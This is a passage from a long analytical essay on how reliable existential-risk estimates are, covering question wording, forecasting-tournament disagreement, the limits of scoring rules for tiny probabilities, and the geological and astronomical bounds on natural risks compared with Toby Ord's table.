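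An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity in the same discussion, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament because most experts already had considered views about the risks and superforecasters are used to turning odds into percentages. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If rewording the question lowered experts' estimates by only a factor of 100, their 3% for AI would become 0.03%, less than half the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, and nobody appears to have published such a test since.

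The public's median estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude between the two wordings, but the ratio between them hardly changed, which may matter more for a ranking. The median for all extinction was 2.5 times the median for AI extinction under the first wording and 2 times under the second. This is a weak test, since AI extinction is part of all extinction and can't sensibly exceed it. Still, it is what one would expect if the wording mostly shifts every answer by the same factor, which would leave a ranking unchanged.

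The danger is greater when one table combines estimates reached in different ways. Ord's AI figure is the product of two percentages, while his asteroid figure starts from a measured frequency. If thinking in percentages raises estimates and thinking in rare events lowers them, the error does not cancel when those two rows are compared. Ord is far more practised with probabilities than the people in the survey, so his bias is presumably much smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

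Asking people directly which risk is larger can also give a different answer from asking for two probabilities. The public's median estimates for the chance of extinction by 2100 were 2% for both AI and nuclear war. But in a separate 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which set no date, 42% of respondents chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction and only 4% chose AI.

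The format of a probability also affects how readers interpret it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks as "1 in X" with different values of X, because some readers take the larger number for the larger risk. Ord's table uses this format. Percentages are no better for figures as small as one in a billion. A common denominator would avoid both problems, at least for risks no smaller than that from asteroids: 100,000 in a million for AI, 1,000 in a million for nuclear war and 1 in a million for asteroids.

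### Correlated answers and unchanged minds

In its announcement of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a high correlation between forecasts for different risks: participants who thought AI more dangerous also tended to give higher figures for biological threats and nuclear weapons. This makes rankings more reliable, because shared errors cancel when two risks are compared. With the spreads for AI and nuclear war given above, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the chance of reversing a hundredfold gap from 17% to about 9%.

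The group medians show the same pattern. The AI experts' median for AI risk was eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' median for nuclear war was seven times the superforecasters'. These differences nearly cancel when the two risks are compared, so the specialists' medians put AI between five and six times as high as nuclear war, almost the same ratio as the superforecasters'. They don't cancel when AI is compared with natural causes, because experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same figure for natural causes. AI comes out about 90 times as dangerous as natural causes on the superforecasters' numbers and 750 times on the experts'. Karger thought people might differ in how fragile they believe the world to be. Such a belief would affect a forecast of war or AI more than a count of asteroids.

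Four months of argument produced little agreement. The AI experts' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The difference in percentage points roughly halved, but the ratio only fell from 12 to 8. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the continued disagreement puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians weighing the evidence. They find it less puzzling if the participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

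Many of the tournament's participants may have barely engaged. A commenter on the announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and one participant complained that feedback was slow and that other people's notes seemed hasty. The institute therefore ran a smaller project with 22 people, half of them worried about AI, like the tournament's pessimists, and half sceptical. Each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk. Karger said they came to understand one another's arguments well but hardly converged. The worried group's estimate of the risk by 2100 stayed at about 25%, and the sceptics' at about 0.1%.

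### Disagreement and error

If everyone in a group answers the same question, the spread of their answers is a minimum for the typical individual's error. The average squared log error equals the square of the spread plus the square of any bias the group shares. With a spread of 1.7 orders of magnitude and a shared bias of one order of magnitude, the typical error would be about two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.

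A group's median can be much more accurate than its typical member, because individual errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But any bias the members share remains, however many people answer. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median on total extinction is narrow, with an upper end only about twice the lower end. It indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters, but doesn't measure how far superforecasters as a class are from the truth. A good short-term record doesn't settle whom to believe either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

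Some apparent disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that writers set the threshold for a global catastrophe anywhere from 10 million deaths to 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million. The XPT superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 54 times as likely as nuclear extinction, so comparing one source's figure for catastrophe with another's for extinction could suggest a large disagreement where none exists. Ord's figures cover more than extinction and a period about 20 years longer than the tournament's, which must explain some of the gap between his 10% for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

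The time period in the question matters just as much. The 22 people in the smaller project differed by a factor of 250 on AI risk by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

Rankings from broader surveys need the same care. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of more than 1,300 experts, 40% foresaw catastrophic environmental risks within ten years, compared with 18% for geopolitical risks and 12% for technological ones, including AI. This ranking nearly reverses Ord's, but the survey's questions were not about extinction.

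People also make the error of not adjusting their numbers when the definition changes. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. In the XPT, nuclear experts had given 3.4% and superforecasters 1.8% for a nuclear disaster by 2050 that kills about 80 times as many people. The experts' figure was only slightly lower for the far worse event, and the superforecasters' figure was higher. The five extra years cannot explain this, though the two studies used different panels.

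Even experts who agree on the definition can start from different historical rates. The Forecasting Research Institute found that most XPT forecasters put the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, while some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team observed that this choice alone could change the forecast by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a severe nuclear winter, which affects estimates of extinction risk much more than estimates of the chance of war.

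All this supports Aird's doubt about Ord's factor of 3. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he joked that the figures could "easily" be off by a factor of 3, and perhaps by a factor of 10 to 50. More seriously, he thought people might reasonably remain unsure of the order of magnitude even after years of work, though he expected asteroid estimates to be better than most. If the XPT participants' estimates followed a bell curve with the same spread, only about 22% of those for AI and about 32% of those for nuclear risk would fall within a factor of 3 of the median.

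A reader who replied to Aird interpreted the caveat differently, as Ord's guess at how much new information might change his estimates. On that reading, a factor of 3 is quite realistic. After four months of argument, the AI experts had changed their estimates by a factor of 2 and the superforecasters by a factor of 1.3, but the two groups were still a factor of 8 apart. Estimates can be very stable and still be far from the right value.

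## Why track records cannot confirm very small probabilities

Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, and the median superforecaster puts it at 0.38%. Weather forecasters can be compared by their track records because they learn the outcome the next day. We can't wait for the outcome of an extinction forecast, so we would have to compare track records on other questions. Those records would also have to reveal errors about small probabilities, but such errors barely affect the usual forecasting scores.

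### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a poor measure of skill. If it rains one day in five, someone who forecasts a 20% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Calibration is also hard to check for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1 in 1,000 chance. If she is right, there is about a 90% chance that none of them happens. If the correct figure is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 99%, so a record with no events is weak evidence for either figure over the other.

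Tournaments therefore use scoring rules, which turn each forecast into a penalty once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe.

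| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | 0.000000000001 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

When a rare event doesn't happen, which is the usual outcome, the Brier penalties for forecasts of 1% and 1 in a million differ by only about 0.0001. Someone who says 60% instead of 50% about an ordinary event that does happen lowers their penalty by 0.09, about 900 times as much. A record that mixes the two kinds of question therefore mostly measures skill on the ordinary ones.

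*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events but is modestly better than chance on the coin flips, gets a better score, about 0.1, and so looks like the better forecaster.

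### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this weakness to argue that no forecaster's track record can support an estimate of AI risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine one forecaster who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 1 in a million. Even if the first has the better record, that may be because she is better on everyday questions, and she may still overestimate rare events by orders of magnitude.

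Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment in which the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F knows and reports every probability exactly. Forecaster G knows them too, but reports 1% for anything less likely than that. They find that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

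A footnote sketches the derivation, which is easy to fill in. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability p below ε. On such an event, G's expected extra penalty under the logarithmic score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

This averages about ε²/4, or 0.000025, over all events, including the 99% on which the two agree. Under the Brier score, the expected extra penalty is (ε − p)², which averages ε³/3, or 0.00000033.

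Luck affects both forecasters' scores, so F needs many questions to show her advantage. The variance V of a single score is 0.25 under the logarithmic rule and 0.039 under the Brier rule. If each forecaster answers a different set of N questions, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 2V/N. For F to be ahead 95% of the time, her expected advantage must be 1.645 standard deviations of that difference, so N = 2V × (1.645/advantage)². This gives about 2 billion questions for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor give 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, leaving out the constants, so they understate their own case by a factor of about 20 for the logarithmic score and about 2 for the Brier score.

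However, this result assumes that F and G answer different questions. Most of the luck then comes from how each forecaster's events turn out, and the rest comes from one of them getting events that are harder to predict. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament usually do, their scores are identical on 99% of them, so luck on those questions cancels out and only luck on the rare events remains. The required number then falls to about 10.8/ε² for the logarithmic score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score.

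| Questions needed for F to be ahead 95% of the time | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| They answer the same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same questions, all on events below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The last row leaves out the questions on which F and G agree. Only four or five of the events in such a set would happen, so a bell curve is a rough approximation, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

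Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". That is wrong for a floor of 1%, since asking a thousand questions about rare events is a large but feasible project. The two forecasters they began with are even easier to tell apart. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is only about 5%, so seeing none would be evidence against the 1% figure.

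The same test would need about 300,000 independent questions to rule out 1 in 100,000 in favour of 1 in a million, and nobody has a record of that size. So although a track record can show that someone says 1% far too often, it cannot confirm that someone who says 1 in a million is right.

A shared set of questions also doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, which is about relevance. Few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections if she announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think a similar gap separates AI extinction from the questions on which forecasters have earned their records. Doing well on a thousand rare-event questions about strikes, earthquakes and resignations would usefully show that a forecaster can handle small probabilities, but it would not show that she understands AI.

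### Does the logarithmic score reward high estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring favors overestimating the probability of rare events. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring, and no later success can make up for it. Overestimating adds only a small penalty each time. They infer that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should report its higher end.

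Overestimating a small probability by a factor of ten carries a larger average penalty than underestimating it by the same factor. The worst possible penalty is much larger for the underestimate, but it is rare. If an event's true probability is 1 in 1,000, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 has an expected extra penalty of 0.0014, while an estimate of 1 in 100 has one of 0.0067, nearly five times as much.

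Uncertainty about the probability changes which report is best, but it doesn't reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be the right figure. Her expected penalty is lowest if she reports the average, about 1 in 200. Reporting 1 in 100 raises her expected penalty by 0.0015, and reporting 1 in 1,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, raises it by 0.0041. She should therefore report a number near the top of her range. That number is also her honest credence, because if each figure is equally likely to be right, she should give the event about a 1-in-200 chance. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the rule elicits the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by their true belief. For a single event that will either happen or not, the mean represents that belief better.

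A forecaster who fears one disastrous score more than she values a good average still has a reason to report a higher probability than she believes. That incentive cannot explain the extinction forecasts in the XPT, though, because the organisers rewarded those for matching other people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate worry about that method, which is that future participants can aim for the tournament's published medians, so the answers may converge without anyone having learned anything.

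### What large forecasting records show

The best evidence that fine distinctions between probabilities carry information comes from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. It divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bands, rounded each forecast to the middle of its band, and measured how much the Brier scores got worse.

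| Number of bands | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | 2% | 40% |

The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their penalties were small to begin with and because a few questions pull the averages up. Even so, the superforecasters plainly knew more than they could express with seven bands. Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bands, each about nine percentage points wide.

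Ord's entire table fits inside the lowest of seven bands, which runs from 0% to 14%. Rounding every forecast in that band to its midpoint, about 7%, worsened the superforecasters' Brier scores by 86% on average, so their low forecasts contained real information. Across all forecasters, rounding worsened Brier scores by only 3% on average and slightly improved them on the typical question. Under logarithmic scoring, it improved scores on the typical question by 7.5%. Most people's distinctions between small probabilities apparently added no accuracy or even reduced it.

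In *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, Jeffrey Friedman told the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, that precision generally helped most at very small probabilities. But his example of a small difference was 5% against 2%, a factor of 2.5, and the data cannot test precision at much lower probabilities. To calculate logarithmic scores, Friedman and colleagues had to replace every forecast of 0% with 1%. Even if all 380 questions had concerned events with a 1 in 1,000 chance, there would have been a 68% chance that none of them happened. At 1 in 10,000, that chance would have been 96%. The forecasts were also short-term, made on average 76 days before a question closed.

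The XPT tested forecasters on subjects closer to existential risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

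Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasting no change on such questions earns a nearly perfect score without any insight. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

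Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
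| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results give some reason to prefer the experts on the pace of AI. If the events were independent, the experts' probabilities would fit the results about 65 times better than the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast AI was improving, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

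It is unclear how far that carries over to extinction, since accuracy in the tournament had no relation to beliefs about existential risk. A person can expect rapid progress and also expect it to go well. Both groups also made the opposite mistake, overestimating progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Underestimating progress in one technology evidently doesn't make people underestimate it in another.

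### Rare events in simulated worlds

History happens only once, so we can observe few rare events and can't learn their true probabilities from the record. Researchers can rerun a computer simulation many times from the same starting point to estimate how likely an event is. The Forecasting Research Institute treated it as an open question whether good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, proposed using simulated worlds to find out.

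*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced such a test for AI models. In one part, the researchers let 15 cities develop in an open-source version of the game SimCity, paused each city twice, and gave 24 models a written report on its condition. The models then estimated the chances of fires, plane crashes and other events over the next three to ten game years. The researchers replayed each city 1,000 times from the pause with different random numbers and counted how often each event occurred.

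The true probability averaged 1.5% on the 940 questions where it was above zero but no more than 5%. Every model overestimated, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%, and none did better than answering 5% every time. The more capable models overestimated less. People also overestimate small probabilities, as they did with rare causes of death. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reports one explanation: when the true probability is near zero, a forecast can be much too high but only slightly too low.

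Part of the models' error was unavoidable. The replays started from the complete state of the city, while the models saw only a report. Lee and colleagues also selected the questions by their true probabilities, which the models could not see. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with incomplete information will, on average, overestimate the probability of events selected for being unlikely. The models also ran on their lowest reasoning settings. The results are therefore better evidence that rare events are hard to forecast than they are of the exact size of the bias.

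With 1,000 replays, the smallest probability the test can register is 1 in 1,000. More computing would lower this limit. A ten-year replay takes about 0.11 seconds on one processor core, so 1,000 cores could run 100 million replays of one city in about three hours, enough for a one-in-a-million event to occur about 100 times. This would give forecasters a track record on very small probabilities, but only in a simulated world with rules written by people.

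### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, conceded much of the case against relying on track records for rare events in a response to Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) had called assessing extreme risks through forecasting tournaments a "masquerade".

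*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) replies that forecasting tournaments were never meant to confirm very small probabilities. The organisers deliberately chose questions that experts put between 10% and 90%, where skill makes a visible difference. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods' power to improve judgement to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events". They add that nobody knows at what probability the methods stop being worth the effort.

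In their own illustration of skill, a superforecaster who sets her alarm threshold to catch half of all real threats also raises the alarm in 16% of cases where there is no threat, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. With this skill, she raises about three true alarms for every false one if half of all cases are real threats, but about 320 false alarms for every true one if only 1 case in 1,000 is real.

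Taleb's central complaint is instead that tournaments test forecasts of whether a loss will exceed some threshold, while the harm depends on how far the loss exceeds it. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) show how much these can differ for "fat-tailed" quantities, such as pandemic deaths, where a few extreme events account for most of the total. Suppose the chance that deaths exceed K is proportional to K^(−α). For α above 1, the expected loss from events beyond K is K times the probability of exceeding it, multiplied by α/(α − 1), which is 2 for α = 2 and 11 for α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put α for pandemics well below 1. The size of the population limits deaths, so the real expected loss is finite, but a good estimate of the chance of crossing the threshold is a poor guide to it.

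This is a serious objection to using yes-or-no forecasts for catastrophes of every size. It is weaker against Ord's table, because extinction does not vary in size and its probability is what we want to know.

Taleb instead recommends precaution. When a danger could spread through the whole system, he thinks people should demand evidence that it is harmless rather than wait for evidence of harm. Tetlock and colleagues reply that precaution also depends on probabilities, though unstated ones. Taleb accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, so someone has to separate those from the serious ones. If nobody judged likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. This reply seems right, but it shows only that people cannot avoid judging small probabilities, not that they judge them well.

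Morris writes that if forecasters cannot tell 0.000001% from 0.001%, some advocates of precaution would treat the lower figure as the higher. In Ord's table, this would raise asteroids and exploding stars to 1 in 100,000, still 10,000 times below AI and ten times below supervolcanoes. But the records from real tournaments hardly extend below 1%. If the minimum were set at 1%, the bottom seven rows would all be tied there, at half the figure for "other human-made risks", and exploding stars would be rated as great a risk as nuclear war. Hardly anyone would accept that, because the low figure for exploding stars comes from astronomy rather than from any forecaster's record.

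## How the smallest risks are estimated and what limits those estimates

Two kinds of evidence support the low estimates for natural risks in Ord's table. Humanity's long survival limits the total natural risk, including risks nobody has discovered. Geology and astronomy show how often events such as large eruptions and impacts occur, but estimating the risk also requires judging whether such an event would end humanity.

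### What 2,000 centuries of survival imply

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of ending the species in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 540 million. At 0.1% per century, it would be 14%, and at 0.01% it would be 82%. We can therefore dismiss a natural risk of 1% per century, and even 0.1% looks somewhat doubtful.

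In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) turned this argument into explicit limits. If the annual extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They calculated the rates at which this chance falls to 1 in 10 and to 1 in a million. Rates above the first limit are unlikely, and rates above the second are almost ruled out. The table also converts their annual limits to limits per century.

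| Survival record | Limit at 1 in 10, per year | Per century | Limit at 1 in a million, per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. A natural risk of 1 in a trillion per century fits the record slightly better than 1 in 10,000 does, so we can't tell from survival alone which is right.

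Ord's figure for supervolcanoes, 1 in 10,000 per century, leaves little room for other risks under the stricter limit of 1 in 8,700. At 1 in 10,000, the genus would have had a 14% chance of lasting 20,000 centuries. Adding his equal figure for natural pandemics lowers that chance to 2%. However, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the argument doesn't quite apply to pandemics, because modern life has made them more dangerous in some ways and less dangerous in others.

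*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) argues that deep history reveals little about how modern civilisation would cope with a natural disaster. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so it did not exist for most of those 2,000 centuries. Applying the same method to the 100 centuries of civilisation gives a 1-in-10 limit of about 2.3% per century for permanent collapse, 20 times higher than the limit for extinction.

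Ord argues that people are now harder to wipe out because they live on many continents and grow many kinds of crops, whereas early humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 years. He and Baum could both be right if extinction has become less likely while collapse has become a new danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions could worsen a natural risk, for instance if a government mistook a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But given the old record, a natural disease could now have a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing extinction only if modern conditions had raised the risk at least 14-fold, or at least 870-fold by the strictest limit.

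### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

People can only look back on a history that their ancestors survived. In the interview, Wiblin asked Ord to imagine thousands of inhabited planets. The people on the surviving planets would all conclude from their history that the risk had been low, however high it actually was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer with a model in which extinction occurs at a rate μ, and some step that makes science possible, such as the invention of writing, occurs at random at a rate θ. If μ is high, only populations that reach the step early reach it at all. Suppose μ is 1 in 1,000 per year and θ is 1 in a million. The few populations that reach the step then take about 1/(μ + θ) years on average, or roughly 1,000. Humanity's history of 200,000 years is far longer than that, so it is still evidence of a low extinction rate. Even if θ is close to zero,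 correcting for this bias only raises the 1-in-10 limit from 1 in 87,000 per year to about 1 in 53,000.

The answer fails if science cannot arise early. If it always took 200,000 years, every scientist anywhere would look back on at least that much history and could infer nothing about the risk from its length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If extinction struck every 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million, and they ask why equally great luck could not have produced scientists much sooner. They also point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia. The timing therefore varied widely, but this hardly shows that science could have appeared within 10,000 years.

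Extinction rates for other species avoid most of this bias, because those extinctions would not have prevented humans from existing. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 5,600 per century. Human-like species typically lasted just under a million years, which implies a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Both rates are below the limit of 1 in 870. They include extinctions that were gradual or caused by competitors, so the rate for sudden catastrophes alone should be lower.

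### Measured frequencies and judged consequences

A supervolcanic eruption produces more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock. In the interview, Ord accepted a chance of about 1 in 200, based on the geological record, that one will occur in the next century. His estimate of 1 in 10,000 for an existential catastrophe from such an eruption therefore implies a 2% chance that an eruption, if it occurred, would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. That 2% is a judgement, because nobody has observed a supervolcanic eruption.

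Even the measured step is uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two published frequencies for eruptions of this size that differ by a factor of 65: one every 1.1 million years, from 2004, and one every 17,000 years, from 2018. With the older frequency and the same 2%, the risk would be about 1 in 550,000 per century, which is about twice Ord's figure for asteroids and comets instead of 100 times.

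The survival record also limits how high we can judge the chance that a supervolcanic eruption would cause extinction. If such eruptions occur in about one century in 200, the genus *Homo* has lived through about 100 of them. It would have had a 13% chance of surviving them all if each had a 2% chance of causing extinction, but only about 1 chance in 38,000 if each had a 10% chance. So 2% is near the top of the plausible range, but the record doesn't provide a lower bound.

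An eruption could kill people far from the volcano by putting particles into the stratosphere that block sunlight and shorten growing seasons. People in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. This is evidence against some researchers' earlier view that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity. In 2024, McGraw and colleagues used climate modelling to find that no eruption was likely to cool the planet by more than 1.5°C, because larger eruptions produce larger particles, which reflect less sunlight for their mass and fall sooner. Other models give different results, and some tree-ring records suggest that much smaller eruptions caused more cooling than this.

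The measured part of the estimate is more reliable for asteroids. Astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and none is on course to hit Earth this century. The chance of such an impact this century is therefore at most 1 in 150 million, a hundredth of the chance in an average century (1 in 1.5 million).

Ord's figure of 1 in a million must come mostly from other objects. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the largest comets hit Earth about as often as asteroids of the same size, but are harder to detect and deflect. Astronomers have also not found all the smaller asteroids, between one and ten kilometres across. For each kind of object, someone must still judge the chance that an impact would end humanity.

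Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, arrives at a far lower figure by making a different judgement. He argues that a ten-kilometre object would leave safe places on Earth, so he counts only objects about 100 kilometres across, which could boil off the top 200 metres of the ocean. He estimates that about 1.5 comets of that size cross Earth's orbit, that each returns every 165,000 years, and that each has a 2.4-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth on each return. For the next hundred years, this gives

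1.5 × (100 / 165,000) × (2.4 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 2.2 in a trillion.

Salotti allows for one or two orders of magnitude of error in his results. But he leaves out smaller objects, which assumes that they have almost no chance of causing extinction. If the chance of a ten-kilometre comet hitting Earth is 1 in 1.5 million per century, and one such impact in 10,000 would kill everyone, these comets add an extinction risk of 67 in a trillion per century, 30 times Salotti's figure.

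### Extending a trend beyond the data

When no known disaster has come close to causing extinction, an analyst can extend the trend from smaller ones. titotal uses a database of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years to show how badly this method can fail. The chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, a pattern known as a power law. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years, or 6 in a billion per century.

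titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude of deaths, and the extension adds seven more. If the line bends down slightly, the answer could be 1,000 times lower or less. The line's slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the 50 years. Over seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the slope changes the probability by 10.5 orders of magnitude. Ord's entire table, from exploding stars to AI, spans only eight.

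Extending a trend less far beyond the data produces smaller errors. Salotti compares two ways of extending the record of lunar craters to estimate how often 100-kilometre asteroids hit Earth. They give 37% and 3% per billion years, which differ by a factor of 12. However, even a reliable trend in past attacks would not account for weapons that nobody has built yet.

### Estimates up to 30 million times lower

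Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for the research organisation Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, thinks Ord greatly overestimated the risks from nuclear war and natural disasters. In 2024 he estimated the chance of extinction from several causes in a typical year between 2025 and 2050. If the annual risk stays the same, multiplying his figures by 100 gives the risk per century.

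| Source of risk | Ord, per century | Grilo, per year | Grilo, per century | Ord's figure divided by Grilo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 5.9 in a trillion | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1.7 million |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.034 in a trillion | 1 in 300 billion | 30 million |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million | 0.022 in a trillion | 1 in 450 billion | 450,000 |

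Ord and Grilo rank the four risks in the same order, even though their estimates differ by two to seven orders of magnitude. They disagree widely about the gaps between risks. AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war in Ord's table and 1.7 million times as dangerous in Grilo's. Supervolcanoes are 100 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets in Ord's table but only 1.5 times as dangerous in Grilo's, a difference too small to mean much.

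Ord's figures include unrecovered collapse, while Grilo's cover only extinction. This explains little of the difference. Ord has said he assumed that extinction and collapse contribute about equally to the existential risk from nuclear war and supervolcanoes, so leaving out collapse would only about halve his figures.

Most of the difference comes from the judged steps. For asteroids and comets, Grilo used Salotti's result, which leaves out everything smaller than the giant comets. For supervolcanoes he multiplied three numbers:

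- a 1 in 74,000 annual chance of an eruption worse than Toba;
- a 0.25% chance that it would cool the planet by at least 5°C;
- a one-in-a-million chance that such cooling would cause extinction.

The 0.25% is the product of two 5% chances, one for each of two past eruptions, that McGraw and colleagues misjudged the size of the volcanic particles. Multiplying them assumes the two errors are independent. If one flaw in the modelling caused both, the chance would be 5%, and the risk would be 20 times higher.

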